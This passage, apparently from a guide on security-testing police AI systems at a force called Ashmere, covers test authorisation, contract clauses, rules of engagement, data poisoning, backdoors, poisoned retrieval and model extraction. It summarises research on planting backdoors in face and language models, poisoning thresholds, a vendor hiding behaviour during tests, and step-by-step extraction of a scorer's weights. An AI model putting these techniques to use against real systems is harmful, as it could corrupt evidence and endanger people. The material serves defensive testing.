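| Tip model and its standing instructions | The vendor, and the company that supplies the underlying language model | The supplier suspends the account, and real tips stop getting summaries |
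| Face search | The vendor and its cloud host | Thousands of test queries slow the service for other police forces |
| Plate alerts shared with neighbours | Every department that receives them | A neighbouring officer stops a car because of a test entry |
| State and federal hot lists | The state agency that manages FBI access, and the FBI | The test breaches the agreement that gives Ashmere its access |

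The last row is the strictest. Under the FBI policy, the Bureau may periodically test whether someone could penetrate the FBI's network through an agency's connection, once it has notified everyone who signed the user agreement. The agency gets no right to attack the FBI in return, so Ashmere should stop its test at the edge of its own network.

Large cloud hosts publish standing rules that let customers test their own rented systems within limits, so Ashmere may only need to read those rules and keep a dated copy. Permission from the language model's supplier is likely to be harder to get. Its standard terms may forbid attempts to copy the model or get round its safeguards, and the testers want to try both.

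The authorisation should name the testers, targets, methods and dates, and each signatory should state what it has the power to authorise. Under NIST's text on penetration testing, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, all parties agree to the rules of engagement before the test begins. Verbal approval from a vendor's sales representative won't help a tester who is reported to the police in a neighbouring county.

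### Clauses to agree before purchase

Ashmere has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. Afterwards the vendor can refuse a test, charge for it or take a year to answer. The contract should include:

1. Permission for the force's chosen testers to attempt data poisoning, model extraction and prompt injection. This clause should override any ban on reverse engineering or bulk queries in the vendor's standard terms.
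2. The same permission from the vendor's suppliers, with proof that the vendor has obtained it.
3. A test twin that runs the same model version, filters and settings as the live service, with test accounts and enough queries for an extraction test.
4. The results of the vendor's own attack tests, the version it tested, and a list of what it left out.
5. Notice of every model update, and the right to delay it until the force has retested.
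6. Access to inputs, outputs and logs. For a report-drafting tool, this must include the first draft, before the officer edits it.
7. Deadlines for fixing failures, with a statement that a successful prompt injection counts as a vulnerability.
8. A ban on training any model with the test data, and written confirmation when the vendor deletes it.
9. A promise not to sue or report outside researchers who follow the force's published rules.

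The FBI policy gives American police forces some support for these clauses. Agencies must require developers to make only the changes that the agency has approved, which supports the fifth clause. A vendor that replaces its language model every few weeks without telling the agency would find it hard to comply. Agencies must also audit outside providers at least every three years and have the authority to inspect them unannounced. But the authority to inspect a vendor does not obviously include the right to attack its model, so the first clause is still necessary.

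These clauses belong in the main contract. American contractors with access to criminal justice information also sign the FBI's Security Addendum, but a force can't add testing rights to its standard wording without the FBI's approval. Texas DPS requires every contractor employee to sign the addendum before getting access. Members of an outside red team who might see real records would also have to sign, and Ashmere should allow time for that.

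### How a test can harm someone

Most security tests risk an outage, but a test on a police system can also lead armed officers to stop someone's car. In August 2020, police in Aurora, Colorado, held a woman and four girls at gunpoint after a plate-reader alert. The stolen vehicle was actually a motorcycle with a Montana plate that had the same number. If a tester planted a false hot-list entry and forgot to remove it, the resulting alert would look just as genuine to the officer who received it.

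Damage to evidence takes longer to appear. If a tester adds an invented tip about a real address to Ashmere's live database, the tip tool could retrieve it months later in place of a genuine one and include it in the summary of a real tip. If the case reaches court, prosecutors will have to work out what the analyst saw, and may have to tell the defence about the test. Deleting the invented tip without telling anyone would make things worse, because nobody could then reconstruct the summary.

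If a tester plays speech near an on-duty officer's body camera, the speech becomes part of a recording that the police may have to keep as evidence. The team should test with a spare camera and actors in a room that the force controls.

Even a test that changes nothing can cause a dispute later, because a defence lawyer may ask whether anyone was testing the face search system on the day it picked out the client. To answer, the force needs a log of the test's exact start and stop times, accounts and record numbers; without it, every search from that month is open to question.

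### When to use a test twin

Any test that could change a police decision should run on a test twin first. This includes tests that use false hot-list entries, planted photos, hostile tips or mass queries. Testers should use the live system only for the few questions a twin can't answer, such as whether a canary record on Ashmere's local list also reaches neighbouring departments. Even then, the record must not be able to set off an alert.

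The copy of NIST's guidance in *CA-8 Penetration Testing* makes a similar distinction. A penetration test may take place mainly in a laboratory, while a red-team exercise gives a more comprehensive picture of real-world conditions. For police AI, the team should move to the live system only after showing on the twin that it can contain and reverse whatever it plans to do on the live system.

Texas DPS's *CJIS Technical Audit 5.9.5* states that criminal justice information copied into a local system keeps its protected status and stays within the scope of the audit. Copying the federal hot list into the twin would therefore give Ashmere a second protected database, probably used by more people than the first. Synthetic data avoids this, but it is less realistic than real records.

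A twin is often much smaller than the live system, so it may exaggerate how often an attack works. Suppose face search software wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons. In a twin with 1,000 photos, about 1% of searches would produce a false match. With Ashmere's 90,000 booking photos, about 59% would produce at least one. A planted photo therefore competes with many more lookalikes in the live system. Likewise, if the twin holds only three tips about an address, the tip tool will always retrieve the planted one.

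A twin also doesn't reproduce normal working conditions. Its analysts know they are taking part in a test, the room is quieter, and the queue is probably shorter. The twin may have no connections to partner agencies, and the vendor's fraud monitoring may be switched off, so a mass of queries that would trigger an alarm on the live service could go unnoticed.

The twin can also drift from the original. Before each round, the team can send the same 200 harmless synthetic tips through both systems, using a test account on the live system that files nothing in the queue. If the two often choose different categories, the twin is a poor copy and the team should find out why. Agreement is only a basic check, because the two might still respond differently to hostile tips.

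### Rules of engagement, item by item

The team should first create synthetic identities, inventing every name, plate, address and face and checking that none belongs to a real person. For plates, the state's motor vehicle agency can confirm that it has not issued a number and will not issue it during the test. An address should be a building that the force controls, because a made-up house number on a real street could send officers to a real home nearby. Faces need the most care because searching real booking photos for a computer-generated face may still return the real people who look most like it. The team should therefore run synthetic faces only against synthetic photos.

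Test records should be marked in a field that staff and clean-up software can read but the language model cannot. If every test tip contains the word "test", the model may treat test tips differently from real ones.

No test should produce a live alert. The team should block outgoing messages from the twin at the network level, since a setting inside the software may reset after an update. The team should then try to send one harmless alert and confirm that the network blocks it. Before the team places a canary record on a live hot list, the list's owner must show that the record cannot match a passing car. If the owner can't show this, the team should skip that test and document the gap.

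One named person also has to have custody of the test data and keep a register of each file, who has copies and where they are. The register should cover the attack inputs as well as the records, because a suspect could use a collection of tips that reliably fool Ashmere's tool. If real information gets onto a tester's laptop, the rules for police data apply to the laptop. According to the California Department of Justice summary of version 6.1, these rules include overwriting digital media at least three times or demagnetising it before anyone without authorisation can reuse it.

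A contact must be on duty whenever the test is running, with the power to stop it and a direct line to the dispatcher who can call back a patrol car. Under version 6.1, staff should report suspected incidents immediately, without waiting for confirmation, so an employee could report Ashmere's own test as an attack. The contact can then explain what happened, so not every analyst has to know about the test in advance. If the contact goes off shift and nobody takes over, the testers stop.

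The team should write its stopping conditions as events that anyone can recognise:

- A test record appears anywhere outside the agreed systems.
- A real person's data appears in a test result.
- An officer receives an alert or assignment that came from the test.
- The live service slows down or starts dropping real tips.
- The testers find signs of a real intruder.
- A major incident means that the force needs its staff or systems back.

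Any participant should be able to stop the test without asking permission. If someone stops it, the testers preserve the logs, and the contact deals with any danger to people before anyone discusses the cause. The chief and the owner of the affected system should both agree before the test restarts.

The team needs to prove that it has removed every test record, because copies can survive in a backup or a partner's database. It gives each planted record a unique number and accounts for all of them at the end. If it planted 25 and can show that it removed only 23, the clean-up has failed, however harmless the other two seem. The owner of each system, not the tester, should run the final search and sign the result. Backups need a note so that anyone who restores one later removes the test records again. The team should keep the audit logs as evidence of what it did. If a model has trained on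 test data, deleting the data doesn't undo its effect on the model, so the owner must restore the earlier model and confirm that the restored file is identical to the original.

### Protection for outside researchers

People without a contract also find weaknesses, and a force should welcome their reports. The FBI policy requires agencies to set up a public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and its explanatory text calls for clear language that authorises good-faith research. An agency may ask researchers for a specific period to fix the problem, but it should not make permission depend on their staying silent indefinitely. The requirement covers only the channel, so a department could publish an email address without authorising any research and argue that it had complied.

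The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors, and it doesn't stop a vendor from suing.

The Supreme Court had already narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), after a Georgia police sergeant looked up a number plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and had only misused it. This helps researchers who have a valid login but break a rule about what they may use it for. It also means a force can't count on this law to deter an insider who searches for an ex-partner's car, though other laws may still apply.

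These protections suit people who look for flaws in computers, but they fit tests of the three AI attacks badly. A researcher who tests a live tip form for prompt injection has to send the police a false tip, which may itself be a crime. Model extraction takes many queries, which the vendor's terms may prohibit. Poisoning a live system fits worst because the Justice Department's policy protects only research designed to avoid harm.

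Legal protection for security researchers varies in other countries. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 was written without a specific defence for security research. The security minister said in December 2025 that the government was looking at adding one, so researchers should check the current law before they start. Belgium has allowed ethical hacking without the owner's consent since 2023, under strict conditions that include prompt reporting. Most researchers elsewhere depend on the owner's permission.

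A force can reduce the problem by publishing exactly what outsiders may do and giving them a safe place to do it. Ashmere could put a copy of its tip form online, connect it to the test twin and invite researchers to attack the copy. The FBI policy also suggests paid bug-bounty programmes and partial login access for selected participants, which would suit the face search better than a public form. Ashmere's promise would cover only Ashmere, so the vendor, its suppliers and the neighbouring departments would each have to make their own. Secrecy rules for police systems might also limit what the researchers could publish.

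## Testing for data poisoning

A test for data poisoning has to show whether an attacker can get bad data into the system and what the data would do there. A team should measure these separately because they call for different repairs. If false corrections to plate readings reach the training set, the vendor needs to check corrections. If 50 bad pictures are enough to plant a backdoor, catching most bad pictures may not prevent one.

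### Four forms of poisoning

The simplest form of data poisoning is a wrong label. If a labeller types B whenever a plate shows an 8, a model trained on those labels will confuse the two characters on any plate. An ordinary accuracy test has a fair chance of finding this, because the errors appear in ordinary pictures.

A backdoor, like the one with the bumper sticker, usually depends on wrong labels too. In a clean-label attack, however, the attacker changes only the pictures, so a supervisor who rechecks the labels finds nothing wrong. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes a subtle trigger, light makeup that the attacker wears in training pictures labeled with another person's name.

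Corrupted records, such as a false hot-list entry or a series of invented tips, can take effect without the system being trained on them, and buyers should name this form of poisoning in the contract. Kiribuchi and colleagues put poisoned retrieval under prompt injection when they match their attack types to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, so a team that followed their list could finish its "data poisoning" tests without testing the tip database.

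Police activity can also distort data gradually, with or without an attacker. Officers find more crime where the software sends them, the records show more crime there, and the software sends them back. Kiribuchi and colleagues' general diagram of an AI system shows data from daily operations flowing back into training. A team should assume this loop exists until the vendor shows otherwise.

### Can an attacker get data in?

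The team can test this by sending canary records through the real write paths. Suppose the vendor of Ashmere's plate reader retrains its model twice a year on a sample of camera images, misreadings that officers have corrected, and pictures from a labelling contractor. The team plants 60 canaries, 20 by each route. Each is a picture of an invented plate with one wrong character in its label, because a correctly labelled picture would pass checks that a poisoned one might fail. The canaries are harmless only if no model learns from them, so the vendor freezes the finished training set, searches it for canaries and removes them before training starts.

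| Route | Canaries planted | Reached the training set | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| Officers' corrections | 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Contractor's labels | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| All routes | 60 | 9 | 15% |

The overall figure of 15% isn't much use, because an attacker would pick the route most likely to work. To get 50 bad pictures into the training set, they would use the correction screen and submit about 143 false corrections. The team should find out whether 143 corrections from one login would make anyone suspicious.

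The zero for camera images is weak evidence that the vendor checks them. If the vendor keeps a random 1% of images and checks none of them, all 20 canaries would still miss the training set 82% of the time. The team needs far more canaries on that route, or an explanation from the vendor of how it selects images. The other two rates are also rough, so the team should report them with confidence intervals.

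A vendor's software may also remove a canary's marks by cropping the picture or stripping hidden fields from the file, so the search should cover the picture itself as well as its number. Otherwise the count of nine may be too low.

The team should also time each step for records that a system consults at run time. A canary tip sent through a staging copy of Ashmere's form might reach the search index in five minutes and remain there a week after an analyst deleted the original.

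*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls backdoor attacks that need access to training data "far from feasible", because attackers often know little about the system and have no authority over the data behind a pretrained model. This is probably right for most suspects, but it is much less convincing for a labeller or an officer with a correction screen.

### What would the data do?

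To find out, the team trains two copies of the model on a test twin. The clean copy learns from 100,000 plate images. The poisoned copy learns from the same images, except that 50 of them now show a certain bumper sticker and have a wrong last character in their labels. Everything else stays the same, including the training settings. The team then shows both copies pictures that neither has seen. With invented but plausible figures, the results might look like this:

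| Measurement | Clean copy | Poisoned copy |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the sticker, misread as the attacker planned (1,000 pictures) | 0.3% | 91.0% |
| Cars with a similar sticker, misread the same way (1,000 pictures) | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary plates, read correctly (10,000 pictures) | 98.4% | 98.3% |

The backdoor succeeds 91% of the time, and ordinary accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points, or ten more errors in 10,000 plates. Two clean copies might differ by that much because training involves random choices, so the team should train each version several times. The poisoned model would pass an acceptance test that measured only ordinary accuracy.

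The clean copy's 0.3% matters because some plates are hard to read even without poison. The similar sticker shows how precise the trigger is. A backdoor that fired on many kinds of sticker would be easier to discover by accident.

One poisoned copy isn't enough to set a limit, so the team should repeat the test with, say, 10, 25 and 100 altered images. If the attack fails with 25 images and succeeds with 50, the vendor knows roughly how many its checks have to stop, and the canary results show how much work it would take to get that many in.

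Ashmere can't do any of this alone, because it doesn't have the training data. If the vendor refuses, the team could run the experiment on an open model of the same general kind. That would show that the attack is possible, but would provide little evidence of how many poisoned images the vendor's own model could tolerate.

### How little poison is enough

Chen, Liu and colleagues added about 50 poisoned pictures to a face recognition training set of around 600,000, and more than 90% of their attacks worked (*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 2017). Their triggers included a pair of ordinary reading glasses. When the trigger was one particular photograph instead of a pattern, five poisoned samples were enough. The attacker didn't need to know the model or see the other training data, so one dishonest member of the data team could carry out the attack.

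These systems matched faces to people in their training data, which is called closed-set recognition. Police searches have to compare faces that the model never saw in training, which is called open-set recognition. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, point out that most earlier backdoor research had studied closed-set recognition.

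*SoK: On the Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) tests open-set systems from end to end, covering 20 combinations of models and 15 attack scenarios. In each system, one model finds the face, another checks that it belongs to a live person and not a photograph, and a third turns it into a template. An accomplice enrols while wearing the trigger, and a backdoor in any one of the three models could be enough to let anyone who later wears the same trigger match the accomplice.

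The researchers multiplied the attack's success rates at each stage to get its survival rate through the whole system. In one system, the poisoned model made the face templates, and the trigger was a small square patch. The face finder detected 99.0% of the faces with the patch, the liveness check let through 20.5% of those, and the template model wrongly matched 97.8% of the remaining pairs. The survival rate was therefore 19.8%, although testing the template model alone would have suggested that the attack almost always succeeds.

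A liveness check is of little use in a police search of video stills. Without one, the patch would work about 97% of the time if the other rates stayed the same. A result from a phone-unlocking or border-gate system could therefore make a police system look safer than it is.

The reverse can happen too. In the same system, a backdoor made the face finder mark the eyes and mouth in the wrong places. 93.4% of those attacks survived, even though nobody had tampered with the model that compares faces. A team that tested only the comparison model would have missed the backdoor.

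Digital tests also overstate how well physical triggers work. Le Roux and colleagues used a beige sticky note as a trigger, and it worked every time in digital tests. When real people held the note up to a camera, it worked about 70% of the time if both pictures came from the same day and about 20% if they came from different days. Covering two of the note's edges with a hand could stop it from working. An attack on a police system would face another obstacle at enrolment, because the accomplice would have to wear the trigger in a booking photo. The study covers only impersonation, whereas many suspects would want to avoid matching anyone.

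The smallest share of poisoned training images that worked in that study was 0.05%, or 50 in 100,000. At 0.01% the attack almost completely failed. Le Roux and colleagues think this is because models learn from images in batches, and a model that sees many batches without a poisoned image forgets the trigger. Chen and colleagues succeeded with about 0.008% on a different kind of system, so a tester shouldn't use either paper's figure as a threshold.

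For language models, the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than their share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

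The same was true of fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that adapts a model to a task. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attacker needed. This result is more worrying for police, because a vendor that adapts a general model to police reports may use only a few contractors and a modest set of examples.

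The face results don't contradict this. Le Roux and colleagues appear to have used a training set of fixed size, so the number and share of poisoned images fell together and the experiment can't separate their effects. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether subtler behaviour needs more poisoned documents, or whether backdoors from the first round of training survive the safety training that commercial models receive afterwards. A force should probably stop accepting a large training set as a defence against poisoning, without treating 250 documents as a fixed threshold.

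### Poisoned records

Ashmere's tip tool retrieves up to ten earlier tips before it writes a summary, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A false tip can have an effect only if it is among those ten, a condition that *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) sets out formally. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) therefore measures retrieval on its own, before the language model reads anything. Even at that stage, a bad document can do harm by pushing a good one out of the results.

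Ashmere's team can measure both steps. Suppose it plants false tips on the twin and runs 200 searches that ought to be unaffected. A false tip gets into the top ten in 120 of them, and its claim appears in the summary in 54 of those. The attack works in 27% of searches, but it is more useful to report the 60% retrieval rate and the 45% rate at which retrieved claims reach the summary, because different people will have to fix each step.

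How a system uses the documents it retrieves greatly affects how often poisoning succeeds. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, tested four designs with the same language model, 921 factual questions and a collection of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, adding one poisoned document per question. The simplest design, which gives the model the ten best-matching passages at once, gave the attacker's answer on 81.9% of the questions it had answered correctly before the poisoning. A design that lets the model search through all the material on a topic and compare its parts did so on 24.4%. Both designs answered about 92% of the questions correctly on clean data.

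In a third design, ten copies of the model debated the evidence. It gave no answer to 41.4% of questions even without poison, though this may be partly because Korn's version differed from the original. A tip tool that often gave no answer would resist some false tips, but it would also fail to summarise real ones, so a team should always report accuracy on clean data alongside the attack success rate.

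In three of the four designs, most of the attack's advantage over a plain false statement came from its wording, which claimed that other sources were out of date. A tipster could similarly claim that earlier callers had confused two neighbours. Korn used only questions for which a correct passage was available. A tip line may hold no truthful tip about the person, so results there could be worse.

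Attackers can use one document against several targets. *UniC-RAG* (2025) reports success rates above 90% against about 2,000 different queries, using 100 texts added to a database of millions. Ashmere receives about 400 web tips a week, so an extra 100 would be noticeable in one day but perhaps not over three months.

Hot lists need a different test because there is no model to manipulate. The team adds an invented plate to the twin's hot list without giving a valid reason, then counts the patrol cars and neighbouring departments that would get an alert and the hours until somebody asks why the plate is there. The team then removes the entry and checks whether the alerts stop everywhere.

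### Feedback from police activity

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2017) uses a mathematical model to show why software that assigns patrols can keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. An attacker could exploit this. In a simplified case, two districts have equal crime and ten recorded offences each, and the attacker files one false report in the north, making the count 11 to 10. Each day the software sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one offence there. After 100 days the count is 111 to 10, and the north appears to have 92% of the crime.

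Reports from the public reduce the effect. If residents of each district also report one offence a day, the count after 100 days is 211 to 110, so the north still has 66% of the count when its true share is half. Ensign and Friedler also found that reported incidents weaken the loop without removing it. They describe a way to adjust the input data so that the software can learn the true rates, which doesn't require access to the software's internals.

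*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated three systems with real crime data from Baltimore. Racial bias grew over time in most scenarios, but not when the pattern of reported crime changed and drew the police elsewhere. The group that got the most police attention at the start was then different from the one that got it at the end, so the system may have looked fair at some point in between. A test should therefore simulate a long period and report how bias changed throughout, not just the result on the last day.

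Ashmere has no patrol software, but any tip scorer that learns from its reviewers' decisions can form a similar loop. If nobody reads the low-scoring tips, nobody can find the important ones among them, and the next version learns that such tips don't matter. Reviewers can break the loop by reading a random sample of low-scoring tips each week. The team can also add a few dozen false tips on a twin, then retrain its scorer several times and see whether the false tips' effect grows or fades.

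### Contractors and vendors as sources

404 Media's investigation of Flock's overseas labellers, produced with support from WIRED, began after Flock accidentally exposed its training materials and an online panel that tracked the workers' output. The jobs included categorising vehicles, according to Wilkins, who covered the findings for Futurism. The published findings concern who can see the footage and include no allegation that anyone altered a label.

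The team should ask the vendor how many people label each picture and whether workers can choose their pictures. If two people label each picture separately and a third settles disagreements, it is much harder for a single dishonest worker to poison the data. Many companies also mix in pictures with known answers to catch careless workers. These pictures wouldn't catch someone who mislabels only cars with the chosen sticker, unless some of them happen to show it.

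Vendors may have their own reasons to influence a system. Stanley (2026) argues in *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), that companies selling report-drafting software also sell other police technology and may want reports to omit it or make it look good. The evidence for this motive is fairly strong. A training slideshow from Vigilant Solutions, a plate-reader company, recommended that police leave plate readers out of their reports where possible. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells an AI report product. Axon sells Tasers as well as Draft One, its report-drafting software.

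Stanley doubts that any company is doing this yet, and cites no case of it. But testing for it costs little. The team records 100 pairs of acted incidents that differ only in whether the officer mentions the vendor's equipment or a competitor's. If the drafts keep the competitor's product in 95 cases and the vendor's in only 70, the vendor should explain the difference. The test doesn't show whether the cause is poisoned training data, a standing instruction or an unintended quirk of the model.

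Stanley compares the risk to the diesel scandal, in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. The recordings should therefore look like an ordinary shift, and the vendor shouldn't know which account the testers are using.

### Three checks and how they fail

Provenance checks trace where each item came from and who changed it. Signed datasets and models can show that nobody altered a file after its owner approved it. Provenance checks help most once a vendor has found a bad label, because it can then pull everything else that worker labelled. They do little against a labeller who signs in properly and types the wrong plate, since the record will show that an authorised person made the entry.

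Outlier filtering looks for training items that stand apart from the rest. One version, spectral signature analysis, examines how the model represents each picture internally and flags the unusual ones. *From Detection to Correction* notes that it struggles with subtle backdoors. It may also remove unpoisoned pictures of rare plates, which would make the plate reader worse for drivers who have them.

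Le Roux and colleagues tried a filter based on learning speed. Their models learned poisoned identities faster than real ones, so the researchers removed the ten identities that a model learned fastest early in training. This eliminated the backdoor in all five types of model, but it also removed nine unpoisoned identities out of thousands. An adaptive attacker would look for a trigger that the model learns slowly, so a team should test the filter against such triggers before relying on it.

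Filters on retrieved text have a similar weakness. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* describes a filter that removes suspicious passages before the model reads them. It detects them partly by their overlap with the question, which is higher for artificial passages than for normal text. But Korn's results suggest that persuasive wording mattered more than tuning for the search engine. A false tip written in natural prose may not overlap unusually with the question, so the filter could miss it.

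Further training on clean data can weaken or remove a backdoor. In one face recognition test in *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), it cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 83% to 3%. The researchers had only 14 pictures of each person, including those kept for testing, and so little data makes a model more likely to forget what it learned earlier. The paper's main purpose was to build backdoors that better survive further training. Souly and colleagues also saw backdoors fade under further clean training, but slowly and at different speeds depending on how they had mixed in the poison. Retraining from scratch on the same poisoned data would teach the model the backdoor again.

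A team should test each check on the poisoned copy and measure how much of the poisoning's effect remains. If retraining cuts the sticker's success rate from 91% to 6%, the retrained copy still misreads cars with the sticker far more often than the clean copy, which misreads 0.3%.

### Backdoors that auditors cannot detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a model, such as a dishonest vendor, can plant backdoors that no test can find in a reasonable time.

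One of their methods works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. With the key, the trainer can change any input slightly so that it carries a valid signature, and the model then gives whatever answer the trainer wants. A tester who can only send queries can't distinguish this model from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A tester who can read the model's internals might notice the signature check, because the researchers made no effort to hide it.

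Their other method withstands even a white-box audit. The trainer uses the agreed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that start the process. An auditor who inspects the finished model and all the training data still can't detect the tampering. The proof covers two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer, and assumes that certain problems about high-dimensional grids or random graphs are hard to solve. It doesn't extend to the much deeper networks used in face search or report drafting, but it gives no reason to think those are safer.

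Poisoned labels are a more hopeful case. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a backdoor planted only through labels can't have this kind of protection. The attacker needs a training process that can learn the trigger rule from labelled examples. An auditor with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the same rule. A rule too hard for the auditor to learn would also be too hard for the model, so the backdoor wouldn't work.

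Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a simple secret rule, the backdoored models distinguished triggers from other inputs 86% to 94% of the time, and the auditor's models did so 85% to 93% of the time. With a rule designed to be hard to learn, both groups of models did no better than guessing. Examples are hard to get, because an auditor who doesn't know that the trigger is a bumper sticker has no pictures of it to learn from. Kaneko used an existing search tool to find likely triggers, which worked well when the trigger was one or two phrases but mostly failed when it required ten at once.

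An auditor can therefore report which triggers the team tried and what happened, but can't certify that a model has no backdoor. More testing and better access improve the chance of finding a backdoor planted by a dishonest labeller, but if the vendor may be dishonest, the auditor also needs evidence of how the vendor trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers used in training and require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take considerably more computing than the training. They also suit a customer who knows how to train the model and only lacks the computers, whereas police forces are buying the expertise too.

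Another option is to add random noise to each picture and average the model's answers, which can mask a small trigger. This fails if the attacker knows how much noise to expect and uses a larger trigger. Too much noise also makes ordinary plates unreadable.

Ashmere can limit the damage without finding the backdoor. The officer's check of the plate still catches misreadings, but if the backdoor stops an alert from appearing, the officer has nothing to check. To catch some of those cases, the force could run a sample of its pictures through a different vendor's reader and investigate the plates that the two systems read differently.

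## Testing for model extraction

An attacker can copy a model using only its answers, without having to get anything into the system as a data poisoner does. A test for model extraction therefore starts by checking who can query the system and how much detail it returns. At Ashmere, the obvious system to test is the face search, because it returns ranked candidates with scores.

### What an attacker gains

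Some attackers want a model's exact parameters, the numbers it learned in training. With these, they could calculate the smallest change to a photograph that would make a face search miss someone, instead of looking for that change by trial and error.

Most attackers would settle for a copy that behaves like the original model, so that they can practise disguises without the police seeing. The copy helps them only if it makes the same mistakes as the original, and ordinary accuracy figures don't measure that.

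Attackers may also want facts about the architecture, such as the number of layers or the open model the vendor started from. These facts do little harm by themselves, but they help an attacker choose a starting point for a copy.

Personal data can leak as well. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) lists recovering training data among the attacks that a copied model makes possible. A face search leaks personal data more directly, through its results. A contractor who ran 10,000 searches and saved the top 20 candidates each time would collect 200,000 results, more than twice the number of booking photos Ashmere holds. Some faces would come up repeatedly and others never, but the contractor could still get a large part of the database without training a model.

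Wang and Luan also cite an experiment in which a backdoor made a model harder to copy, so a model that resists extraction may still be compromised.

### The simplest case in full

Suppose a scorer turns each tip into 20 numbers, x₁ to x₂₀, and returns the probability p that the tip is worth following up. Logistic regression, one of the oldest methods for this, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds a constant b:

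z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

It then converts the total to a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). An attacker who sees p can reverse this step, because z = ln(p / (1 − p)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in 21 unknowns (the 20 weights and b), and 21 queries recover the whole model if no equation follows from the others.

The easiest choice is one query with every input at 0, then 20 queries that each set a different input to 1 and leave the rest at 0. If the first query returns 0.1192, then b = ln(0.1192 / 0.8808) = −2.00. If setting only the first input to 1 returns 0.2689, then z = −1.00 and the first weight is −1.00 − (−2.00) = 1.00. The other 19 queries give the remaining weights in the same way.

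If the system rounds the score to two decimal places, the first answer becomes 0.12, which could stand for anything from 0.115 to 0.125, and the second becomes 0.27. The attacker then knows only that the first weight lies between about 0.93 and 1.07.

But an attacker who can change an input in tiny steps can recover the lost precision. They search for the point where the displayed score changes from 0.12 to 0.13, because the true probability there is 0.125. Halving the search range 20 times finds that point to about one part in a million. Each equation then takes about 20 queries instead of one, or 420 in all.

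An attacker who sees only a yes or no needs about as many queries. If the software answers yes when the probability is above 50%, z is 0 wherever the answer changes. From twenty such points, each found with 20 queries, the attacker can work out the weights except for their overall scale, since doubling every weight and b would leave every answer unchanged. After about 400 queries, plus a few to find a first yes and a first no, the attacker can reproduce the decisions but not the probabilities.

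With rounding, copying this model takes 20 times as many queries, but that is still only 420. An attacker limited to 100 queries a day would finish on the fifth day. Coarse answers protect better when the inputs are tick-boxes, because an attacker cannot change them in tiny steps to find the point where the answer flips.

### Measuring a language model's width

Linear algebra can also reveal facts about a much larger model. At its last step, a language model multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed matrix to get a score for every word in its vocabulary. The length of this list is called the hidden width.

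In a toy model with five words and a hidden width of two, each answer is a column of five scores, but the model makes every column by mixing the same two fixed columns. Given two answers that aren't multiples of each other, any third answer is therefore a mixture of them. If the answers are placed side by side in a table, its rank, which is the largest number of columns that can be chosen so that none is a mixture of the others, never exceeds two. With a real model, the attacker collects answers to more prompts until the rank stops rising, and that final rank is the hidden width.

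Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used this method on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). For under $20, they found the widths of two older OpenAI models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048), and recovered the final matrix of each, except for an unknown mixing of its columns. The companies' interfaces showed scores for only the most likely words, so the researchers used a setting that raised other words' scores enough to make them appear. OpenAI and Google later changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

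Knowing the model's width would hardly help a suspect, but it could help a police force whose test access includes raw scores. A change in width between two tests would prove that the vendor had replaced the underlying model.

### Why cryptographers work on this

Neural networks alternate linear steps, like the weighted sum above, with nonlinear ones. So do symmetric ciphers, which lock and unlock messages with the same secret key. In both cases an outsider can choose inputs, watch the outputs and try to work out the hidden numbers. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, say this resemblance is why extraction has become a branch of cryptanalysis, the study of breaking ciphers. Someone extracting a model has one advantage over a codebreaker, because nobody designs a network's nonlinear steps to protect its weights,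 as cipher designers do to protect the key.

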